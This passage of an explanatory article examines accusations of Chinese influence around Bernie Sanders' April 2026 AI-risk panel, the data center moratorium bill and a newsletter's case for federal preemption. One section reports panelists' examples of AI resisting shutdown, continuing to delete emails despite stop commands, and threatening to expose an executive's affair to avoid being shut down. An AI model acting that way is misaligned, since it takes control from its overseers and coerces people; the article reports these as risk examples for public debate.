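# Accusations of Chinese influence after Bernie Sanders' April 2026 AI panel

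## The Sanders panel and the kinds of claim made about it

On the evening of April 29, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the US Capitol on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Two of his four guests spoke from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised the guest list before anyone had spoken. Other officials and investors, conservative outlets and a newsletter titled "Beijing's Trojan Horse" later described the panel, and American opposition to data centers, as serving a Chinese effort to slow American AI. These accusations differ considerably, and judging them requires some knowledge of what happened at the event, the data center bill that critics linked to it, and what a critic might mean by Chinese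 influence.

### The event

The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and Sanders streamed it live. Some accounts date it to April 30 because it was already 7 a.m. that day in China. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sat beside Sanders. Tegmark had organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Krueger had initiated a one-sentence statement, also from 2023, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war; the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The two guests on video were Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs China's national expert committee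 on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who sits on that committee and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

The event seems to have had no committee status. Sanders announced that he would be "hosting a discussion", in a statement reprinted in Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, describes it as a public meeting that Sanders convened and chaired. In FindTube's transcript, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, Sanders opens without naming any Senate committee, and no other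 senator speaks. He is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority side) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, but a committee's chair calls its hearings. Xue and Zeng were therefore one senator's invited speakers, and nothing they said entered the record as committee testimony.

### What Sanders and the American-side researchers argued

Sanders called for international cooperation but was vague about its form. He asked why governments had not regulated AI by treaty, as they had nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He argued that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev distrusted each other but still saw that a nuclear war would be bad for both their countries, and that losing control of AI would likewise be bad for both the United States and China. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he told reporters that day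 that competition with China did not rule out working together on safety, and that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same.

Sanders became more specific on May 11, with Trump and Xi about to meet. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior, to ensure that AI models are safe and effective, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. He described superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

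Tegmark and Krueger made most of the case for urgency. Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had exaggerated in putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Both thought the figure too low and gave personal estimates. Tegmark said the risk was probably much higher than 20 percent if companies went on without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acts. Krueger also pointed to surveys in which most experts publishing at the leading conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something as bad. No one on the panel contested the numbers, because Sanders had invited nobody who thinks the danger is remote.

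Krueger then explained how people could lose control of AI, a concern that applies more to agents, which companies build to act on their own over long periods, than to chatbots. The usual plan for controlling an agent is to give it the right goals, but researchers do not know how to do that reliably. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it cannot pursue its goal while it is off. As a small example, Krueger described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox and repeatedly told it to stop as it went on deleting emails. Tegmark described a test in which an AI learned from company email that the executive due to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Krueger had recently asked a workshop full of specialists whether the problem of detecting a bad goal before it did damage was solved, and no one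 raised a hand. Tegmark said he had given up his own research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained AI system arrives at its answers, because the systems' power was growing much faster than anyone's understanding of them.

The two men's remarks about China matter most for the later accusations. Sanders asked Tegmark to answer AI companies' objection that regulation would make America lose the race. Tegmark spoke of Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and said that permitting such products "because China" made no sense. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell anything, as drug makers and sandwich shops must, a proposal that did not depend on what China does. On superintelligence, however, both researchers described a halt by agreement. Krueger said that Washington had never seriously proposed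 a halt to Beijing, so nobody could claim to know that Beijing would refuse. Tegmark argued that the two governments would not need to trust each other, because neither wants to lose power to a machine and each would hold back for its own sake.

Tegmark's argument works only if both governments come to believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and he conceded that the belief would first have to spread among national security officials. A government that expected to keep control would still want to build it first. Neither he nor Krueger described how one country could check that the other had stopped, which would worry anyone who suspects that China would sign a treaty and cheat.

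### The data center moratorium bill

On March 25, five weeks before the panel, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would temporarily ban building or upgrading AI data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI. Existing sites could keep running. The bill defines an AI data center as any site used to develop or operate AI models at scale, or any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

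The pause has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that

- require federal review and approval of AI products before their release;
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- keep later data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, bar subsidies for them, require union jobs, and let affected communities reject them.

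One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. If Congress could not agree on this very large program, the pause would remain in force.

The bill's export section would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI training, to any country without comparable laws. People who call the bill a gift to China tend not to mention this section. Comparable laws would have to include protections for workers and electricity customers as well as safety rules, so probably very few countries would qualify at first. China would lose legal access to American AI hardware unless it passed similar laws. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presented the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

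The bill has made little formal progress. On the day of its launch, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and at the end of August LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action and Sanders as the only sponsor. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version only on June 24, with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By late August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) listed fourteen. Also on June 24, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium, as Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone calls for national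 data center moratorium*. His committee was preparing to vote on data center legislation, but a moratorium was not under consideration, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) wrote in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*.

The November midterm elections improved the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and data centers figured in 41 ballot measures in ten states (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). On November 17, a group of House Democrats and members-elect, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, called for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could also veto it.

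The panel was separate from the bill. Sanders never mentioned the bill at the Capitol, and none of the four panelists brought up data centers. Sanders mentioned them only in passing. In his opening remarks he cited the nearly $700 billion that four AI companies were expected to spend on building them in 2026, and near the end he named opposition to them as one sign that people were beginning to stand up to the industry. Critics still linked the panel to the bill. A Fox News piece published before the event described Sanders as "cozying up" to Chinese AI governance officials while backing policies that would hamper America against Beijing. But a treaty and the bill would affect China differently, so showing that the bill would help China doesn't show that a treaty would. A treaty would restrain both countries at once, if both kept it. The bill's moratorium would stop American construction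 immediately and put pressure on China only through its supply of hardware.

The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

- March 25: Sanders introduces the moratorium bill in the Senate.
- April 29: Sanders holds the panel at the Capitol.
- May 11: Sanders asks Trump and Xi to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.
- June 24: Ocasio-Cortez introduces the House version of the bill.
- August 10: Sanders (2026) writes to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development.
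- September 16: the date set for Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties in private, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.
- November 3: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- Week of November 9: Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urges his party to pass a moratorium while it still holds the majority, as Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026).
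- November 17: House Democrats call for passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.
- December: the outgoing Congress enters its last full month.

### Benefit, promotion and direction

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion or policy in another country, often with its source hidden. It can work by amplification, which means repeating or boosting a view that already exists, and much of the activity at issue here would count as that. Sanders' office counted more than 100 American communities with data center moratoriums by March 2026, so a foreign campaign starting after that would have had plenty to amplify. State media are outlets that a government owns or controls, in this case mainly CGTN, China Daily and Global Times. They publish under their own names, so their role is much easier to trace than that of a network of fake accounts.

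"Chinese influence" can stand for any of three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The benefit claim is that a policy would help China. It alleges no Chinese conduct and could be true even if Chinese officials didn't know about the policy. To support it for the moratorium, a critic would need something like an estimate of the computing capacity America would forgo during the pause, compared with what China could add in the same period under the export ban.

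The promotion claim is that Beijing encourages the policy, openly or covertly. Evidence for it would include a run of state media articles urging Americans to block data centers, or fake accounts that investigators had traced to people working for the Chinese government. Such evidence wouldn't show whether the articles or accounts changed anyone's mind.

The most serious claim is the direction claim, that Beijing directs or pays the people who advocate the policy. To support it, a critic needs a contract, a bank transfer or a written instruction. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) also covers this kind of relationship. It requires people who do political work in the United States at the request of a foreign principal, such as a government or party, or under its direction or control, to register with the Justice Department. An American who independently reaches a view that Beijing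 also holds does not have to register.

Critics often argue that because a movement wants what Beijing wants, Beijing is probably directing it, or the country should treat it as though Beijing were. The inference has some force, since a government that stands to gain has a motive, which is a reason to investigate. It is much weaker when people have motives of their own. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, said in July that he would support local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire" about data centers, according to Newsweek. Electricity bills are enough to explain that anger without Chinese influence.

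It also matters whether a direction claim about the panel concerns Xue and Zeng or Sanders. Xue and Zeng hold positions on a national committee in China, which is a reason to ask whether they were free to disagree with their government. Those positions don't show whether anyone in Beijing influenced Sanders' decision to invite them.

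## The charge that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke for Beijing

The first critics attacked the guest list in the three days before the panel, so they were objecting to who Xue and Zeng were rather than to anything they said there. Some called the two men government officials, and others said they were close to the Chinese Communist Party. This is partly right. How much it matters depends on which of their statements an American listener had to take on trust.

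### The attacks of late April

Bessent criticised Sanders on Monday, April 27, according to Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026). His post on X, which Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* quotes at length, accused the senator of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela, for advice on the economy. Responsible Statecraft reported his argument that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard". Bessent did not claim that Beijing was behind the event, and his objection, taken literally, would apply to guests from any foreign country.

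Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, posted the same day about Tsinghua University's "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", according to Fox News. He had a recent grievance, as China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. The startup's founders had already moved to Singapore, but Beijing stopped them from leaving China during the review. Harrigan wrote that Sanders now wanted to give China "a seat at the table". His complaint about Beijing's lack of reciprocity is reasonable, but joining one senator's discussion by video gives no one a role in deciding American policy.

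Fox News described the guests as "Ministry of Science-linked officials" who support China's preferred model of AI governance. The most measured critic in its article was Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said he respected Sanders' concerns but called them overstated. He thought Americans should discuss child safety and job losses without partnering with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party".

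The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made the broadest case. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll wrote that Sanders was working with people "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". The article quoted only one word from Andreessen, who called China's involvement "concerning". Andreessen must have made the criticism by the afternoon of April 29, when Semafor reported Sanders' response to it. Stoll also connected Tsinghua with Chinese cyber-espionage, including the targeting of Alaskan networks in 2018 around trade talks with the state's governor. The article does not tie Xue, a public policy scholar, to any of this. The state runs China's leading universities, so a rule against guests from compromised institutions would probably exclude most prominent Chinese academics.

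Stoll's article also contains a promotion claim, from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir. Lonsdale said that China's leaders encourage "regressive socialist views" in the United States to slow it down, and that it was hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive. Stoll gives no evidence for this and doesn't make clear whether Lonsdale was talking about the panel.

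The harshest words came from Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee. "He is a threat to national security," Crawford said of Sanders, according to Crooks and Liars' *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026). Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat* reports that he was speaking on Fox Business, and a clip was circulating by the morning of April 29. The grounds he gave were that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War and "embraces Chinese communism", not the secret knowledge that his position might suggest. The quoted remarks do not mention Xue or Zeng, and Particle News noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

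### Sanders' reply

Sanders' reply, that scientists could meet if Trump and Xi could, is hard to fault as an answer to people who object to any contact, and Bessent soon strengthened that answer. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that on May 14, two weeks after the panel, Bessent said American and Chinese delegations at the Beijing summit were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. After that, he could no longer object in principle to discussing AI safety with China. He could still argue that a government negotiating from strength is different from a senator seeking advice, and he did say that Beijing was interested in guardrails because America was ahead.

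Sanders' comparison does not answer a second objection, that an audience might have taken Xue and Zeng for independent scientists. When Trump meets Xi, everyone knows that Xi speaks for China, but Xue and Zeng appeared as scientists. The full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Sanders did disclose part of their official role. He mentioned their places on the national AI governance committee but left out that Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng then made their role a little less clear by saying that scientists must keep "a very independent role" and that all four speakers came from science and science policy.

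### The two men's posts

Xue is a government adviser as well as a professor. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, where he later led the school of public policy, according to *Lan Xue*, his profile at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College. He is now dean of that college, runs I-AIIG, chairs the national expert committee and advises the State Council. He is also an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon, a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington and a member of the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration. The University of Hong Kong listed the same posts for a conference in 2026, so they appear to be current.

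The title of counsellor is easily confused with State Councilor, a senior post in the Chinese government. A counsellor of the State Council does research and makes suggestions. The State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) describes a ceremony at which Li Keqiang, then premier, appointed eleven counsellors. Li asked them to investigate problems, report on them realistically and propose workable solutions. He also described the counsellor system as work for the Party's united front, its effort to win over influential people outside its own ranks, and the head of the Party's United Front Work Department attended. So counsellors have no power to decide policy, but their post is not politically neutral.

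Counsellors do seem able to disagree with ministries. In the South China Morning Post's *Top Beijing think tank The Counsellor's Office reveals the secrets*, a Counsellors' Office member surnamed Wang recalled that he and his colleagues had "very heated debates" with the Ministry of Finance over tax cuts. He said reports to the State Council set out differing opinions. But arguing over tax rules inside the government is much safer than criticizing the government on a livestream from the US Capitol. The premier picks the counsellors and can presumably drop them, which gives Xue a reason to avoid embarrassing Beijing abroad, whether or not anyone tells him to.

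Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on AI expert bodies for the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists him as a board member of the national committee that Xue chairs. Xue explained at the panel that this committee drew up principles to guide Chinese AI policy. Fox News reported that one of the two guests had told TIME he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". The article calls him "Li", but judging by the context he is almost certainly Zeng.

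A bureau of the Beijing city government supervises Zeng's institute, according to Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's partners. The university also describes the institute's research on long-term risks from AI, its contributions to "national strategies" and its ambition to "amplify China's voice". People who suspect the institute of promoting China's standing abroad can cite this description from its own partner.

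These bodies may take different lines despite their state backing. China also has a national AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Xue helped establish, according to Fox News. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that the association's listed members include Tsinghua and the Institute of Automation but not Zeng's own safety institute. The association's loose structure lets the government promote several voices without choosing between rival institutions, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In a field crowded with rival institutions, two advisers could easily disagree with each other or with a ministry.

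### What they said at the Capitol

Xue stayed closer to official positions than Zeng did. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks of AI, Xue said it was "trying to balance between innovation and safety". He said regulators act quickly, accept that their rules will have holes, work with companies to find risks, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He acknowledged that the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there". When Sanders asked about children, Xue mentioned new regulations meant to ensure that online information is accurate and true. He did not mention that Chinese authorities also use their control of online information to censor political speech, and neither Sanders nor anyone else on the panel raised it.

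Xue made three suggestions about relations between the United States and China. The first was to drop the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries are in an AI race. He said that the leading companies are mostly American and Chinese today, but a disruptive innovation could change that, so the real race is among companies everywhere to build useful and safe models. He also wanted the two governments to find "safe zones" for cooperation, with safety standards as an obvious candidate, and to help poorer countries get access to AI.

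All of this would suit Beijing, since Americans who did not believe in a race would have less reason to keep advanced chips from China. Xue's tone was also rather different at home. In a speech to a Tsinghua conference, which a university institute published on July 30, he described computing infrastructure, good institutions and public trust as sources of "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition". The translation in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, which Xue reviewed, ends by calling such a system a strategic foundation for China's move from "technology follower" to shaper of global technology. The speech doesn't flatly contradict his panel answer, since he never denied at the Capitol that companies compete, but he did not mention this national ambition to the American audience.

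Xue had probably prepared his answers. In the text that Tsinghua University's I-AIIG published on May 13, Sanders asks a question quoting an earlier lecture in which Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". In the transcript of the event, Sanders never asks it, but Xue gives roughly the matching answer while adding to something Zeng had said. Most panelists would prepare if they had questions in advance, so this doesn't show that an official approved the text, but it does make it less likely that Xue said anything by accident.

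Zeng was much less like a diplomat. He said "we should stop superintelligence", repeating a position that he, Xue and Tegmark had all endorsed in a public statement. His reason was that nobody has evidence of a practical way to keep it from causing a catastrophe. He cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, whose theorems limit what mathematics can prove, to argue that a provably safe AI may be impossible. That inference is loose, because the theorems rule out a general method for settling every question but not proofs about particular systems. He also said that his institute had sorted AI threats into 94 classes and could match each to a human behavior, and that AI is therefore "a mirror" of the people whose data trained it.

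Zeng then disagreed with Krueger, who expected a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat other animals. He thought humans might become kinder to other species and so teach AI to be "super altruistic". He said he was not against powerful AI, only against its current design. Only his remarks about children sounded like a government briefing. He returned to Sanders' earlier question to describe a regulation by ten Chinese ministries on AI services that imitate human companions.

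Zeng's position on superintelligence fits awkwardly with Chinese policy. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. Johnson's example is an institute founded in 2020 with backing from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The same city government oversees Zeng's institute, and the same ministry backs the committee he sits on. Zeng was not openly defying the Party, since a person can consistently want general intelligence and oppose superintelligence. But a spokesman sent to present the Party's strategy would be unlikely to talk about superintelligence as he did.

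Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned export controls or data centers, and neither asked the United States to slow down on its own. Zeng's call to stop superintelligence comes closest to such a request, but it would bind Chinese laboratories too. The Washington Post attacked Sanders in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which, according to Pekingnology, said that the two academics had made the case for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. This milder description isn't quite accurate either. Xue listed UN bodies among efforts that he called fragmented and not effective enough, and Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall that he had once briefed the Security Council.

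### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's account

The fullest case against the two men appeared on May 18, in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute is a think tank that promotes policies favorable to Bitcoin, and the report's author, Sam Lyman, used to be an adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, according to Domino Theory. Most of the report is about money and state media. In the passage on Xue and Zeng, Lyman calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign".

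Lyman gets their main posts right and reports how often Chinese state media had featured them, which Sanders' audience did not hear. Zeng wrote a 2022 opinion piece for China Daily that borrowed Xi's foreign-policy slogan about a shared future for mankind. Global Times had published him at least four times since 2023. China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. Lyman also quotes Xi saying that AI can help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", which is hard to reconcile with Xue's advice to stop talking about a race.

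Lyman concludes from this record that the two had spent years carrying out a state media "playbook" on "exactly the same set of US policy debates the moratorium addresses". But the moratorium is about data centers, while the appearances he describes concern AI governance and American chip restrictions.

His treatment of one interview has more serious faults. In the interview, which CGTN aired on February 20, 2025, Xue discussed how the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model despite limited computing power.

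- Lyman writes that the interview took place "less than three months" before the panel, and later that Xue spoke in Washington "two months later". The gap was fourteen months, as Lyman's own dates show.
- He first presents the word "counterproductive", applied to American chip restrictions, as part of CGTN's summary of Xue's argument. Further on, he writes that Xue himself used the word.
- He states that Xue delivered the same position on export controls at the Capitol. Xue said nothing there about export controls.

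The wrong interval and the invented repetition make it look as if Xue practiced an argument in the interview and then delivered it at the panel. Without those errors, Lyman's evidence is that Xue told a Chinese broadcaster in early 2025 that chip restrictions had pushed Chinese firms to innovate, and that he talked about other things in Washington over a year later. The later interactive version of Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI* drops the "three months" from its entry on Xue, but other entries still describe him as making the case against export controls to the Senate.

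Sanders' bill itself contains export restrictions, so an envoy opposed to export controls would have been an odd choice to help pass it. Lyman also offers no evidence about how Sanders picked his guests, which would be needed to show that Beijing directed the panel. A simpler guess is that Tegmark, who had backed the same statement on superintelligence as Xue and Zeng, already knew of them.

### How much the affiliations matter

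A more careful critic could object to the invitation without claiming that Beijing arranged anything. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, made one version of this objection in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington*, writing that the guests' presence had served to "legitimize China's AI playbook". His objection is about the effect of their presence, so it would hold even if both men were sincere.

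There is some evidence for the charge. The Chinese government probably backs the national AI safety association mainly because it wants a part in global discussions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An appearance at the US Capitol serves that aim, and Xue's institute publicized it a week later in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which describes "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". The article says the participants treated AI governance as a "global public good", a phrase nobody uses in the transcript, and it includes mutual recognition of standards among Xue's safe zones, though he had not mentioned it. It also leaves out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger, so a Chinese official who read only this version would have thought the event more useful than it was.

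In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, Rosen (2026) objected to taking lessons in AI ethics from a country with China's human rights record. That would be a good reason to refuse advice from the Chinese government, but it is a weaker reason to refuse to hear a Chinese researcher, who did not choose the government's policies and may not be free to criticise them.

This lack of freedom is the best argument for discounting what the two men said. Chinese scholars who hold official posts cannot openly contradict the state on sensitive subjects without risking those posts, and perhaps more. But not every statement deserves the same skepticism. Tegmark and Krueger also made Zeng's claim that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and any American laboratory can dispute it with evidence. Zeng's employer has no bearing on whether it is true. Xue's assurance that China regulates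 AI "in a balanced way" deserves more skepticism, because most of the audience could not check it and he had reasons to present his country well. Sanders could have addressed this by inviting an independent specialist on Chinese AI policy, or by asking Xue about censorship.

Defenders of the invitation can also point out that both men have long worked with foreigners on these questions. Zeng briefed the Security Council on AI about three years before the panel, by his own account, and Xue's ties to American universities go back to the 1990s. In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, co-chaired the launch of an international network for research on AI governance, according to Beijing Normal University. Much of this record predates the moratorium bill by years, so it is unlikely that either man took up AI safety as a cover for influencing the debate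 over it. The record is weaker evidence of independence, because a scholar can do valuable international work that also suits his government. The 2025 launch took place at a conference of an alliance for science in the Belt and Road region, the area covered by China's overseas infrastructure program.

The limits on Chinese speech can even make a statement more informative. If Zeng could say only what the authorities tolerate, then they tolerate a prominent adviser telling an American audience that the world should stop superintelligence. That is well short of a commitment by Beijing to stop. But Krueger had complained that Washington had never seriously asked whether China would agree to a halt. Zeng's freedom to say this in public is a modest reason to ask.

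## The "Trojan Horse" newsletter and its case against state AI laws

The critics of late April attacked Sanders for his choice of guests, but Alexander Muse, who writes the conservative newsletter "amuse on X", thought the guests hardly mattered. Muse (2026), in *Beijing's Trojan Horse*, called the panel "a useful spectacle" and "a distraction". The Trojan horse of his title was a network of American nonprofits that lobby state legislatures, not the panel guests Xue and Zeng. His remedy was federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. Congress had been fighting over that idea for about a year before the panel.

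The essay appeared within two days of the panel, probably on April 30. A personal blog reposted a long passage from it on May 1, and the account below is based on that passage.

### Muse and his readers

Muse built much of his audience anonymously. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced the X account @amuse to him and described him as a 53-year-old business consultant in Dallas. In early 2025 the newsletter had 72,000 subscribers and the account had 603,000 followers, including the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump, reposted the account to his 218 million followers and replied to it more than 25 times within a few weeks. By early January 2026 Muse had published 794 issues of the newsletter, about one a day, according to Reletter's directory entry *amuse on 𝕏 by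 Alexander Muse*. His essays can therefore reach policymakers, though nothing indicates how many of them read this one.

Czopek also found that the account regularly shares false claims, such as that Michigan had more registered voters than eligible citizens. That record doesn't refute the essay, but it is a reason to check its details. Muse gets several wrong in his description of the panel. He describes Sanders on a stage, "flanked by two advisors to the State Council", agreeing as the talk turns to ways of holding back American AI. Xue and Zeng appeared on a screen, only Xue advises the State Council, and the halt that Tegmark and Krueger described would have applied to China too.

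### From 38 statehouses to federal preemption

Muse's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An influence operation works best when it does not look like one.
2. The real damage to American AI therefore happens quietly, "week after week, in 38 state legislatures".
3. A coalition of nonprofits is doing this damage, and its "funding and intellectual lineage" go back to the same "ecosystem" that gave Xue and Zeng a platform.
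4. If the coalition succeeds, state laws will constrain the technology on which American power depends.
5. Federal preemption of those laws is therefore "a national security necessity" and no longer just something that opponents of regulation would like.

The number 38 probably comes from a count of legislation. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, as cited by Project Liberty (2025), 38 states passed or enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* gives almost the same figures. If this is Muse's source, he has presented the number of states that adopted any AI measure as the number where one coalition is active.

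The argument depends most on "intellectual lineage", which Muse uses in two senses. At first he traces the nonprofits to the people who gave Xue and Zeng a platform. This has some basis, since Tegmark, who sat beside Sanders, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns openly against preemption. A few sentences later, though, Muse writes that the lineage "runs through Beijing-aligned framings", which suggests that the nonprofits' ideas are in some sense Beijing's. Sharing a platform with a Chinese scientist doesn't show that. The heads of three leading AI companies signed Krueger's 2023 statement on extinction, so American worries about AI can be traced to the companies Muse wants to protect at least as directly as to Beijing.

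The reposted passage names no nonprofits, but the groups that lobby for state AI laws are easy to find because they publicize their work. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and several allies, including Public Citizen and Demand Progress, gathered thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters. Muse himself says that the coalition has operated "in plain sight for over a decade". To argue that only its purpose is hidden, he would need evidence about that purpose.

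The best-known state bills also seem like an odd means of sabotage. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would require developers to disclose information and report safety incidents, and would bar the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, proposed similar transparency rules, along with outside audits and whistleblower protections. Such rules cost companies money, and a ban on releasing a model could cost a great deal. But Muse would have to show that these costs are large enough to affect competition with China, and he gives no estimate in the passage.

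Opponents of preemption also have motives unrelated to foreign influence. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that preemption would remove legal protection for employees who report dangers. The coalition cited the death of a teenager named Adam. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs in his case, and the coalition argued that no employee would have had legal protection to report them outside the company.

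The remedy also fits the complaint badly. The subtitle in the blog's repost refers to a network "quietly strangling American data centers", but a law preempting state rules for AI developers would probably not stop a county from refusing to zone land for a data center. Preemption would also strike down state laws on the same subject that no nonprofit had lobbied for.

### The Manhattan Project test

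Muse says he can separate "honest AI safety advocacy from de facto strategic alignment with Beijing" with "a single yes-or-no question". He calls this the Manhattan Project test, after the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The reposted passage ends before he asks the question. Judging by the name, the question is probably something like whether one would have paused the project while a hostile power worked on its own bomb.

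A question like that would be bad at identifying foreign agents, as the history of the real Manhattan Project suggests. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who was not a foreign agent, left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Klaus Fuchs stayed, did valuable work on the bomb and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. If they had been asked whether the work should go on, Fuchs would presumably have said yes and passed, while Rotblat would have failed. An agent who knows about a test can also give the expected answer.

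Asked whether America alone should stop developing superintelligence, many honest people would say "it depends". Tegmark and Krueger argued for stopping it by agreement with China. Forcing them to answer yes or no would hide the part of their position that matters most here.

Muse might answer these objections by pointing to the words "de facto", since he is asking what a policy would do, regardless of whom its supporters serve. The test would then support only the claim that the policy would benefit China, which is fair to debate. But calling the people who pass it "honest" is a judgment about their motives, and a person's view on whether to pause a weapons program is weak evidence of motive.

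### The argument from convergence

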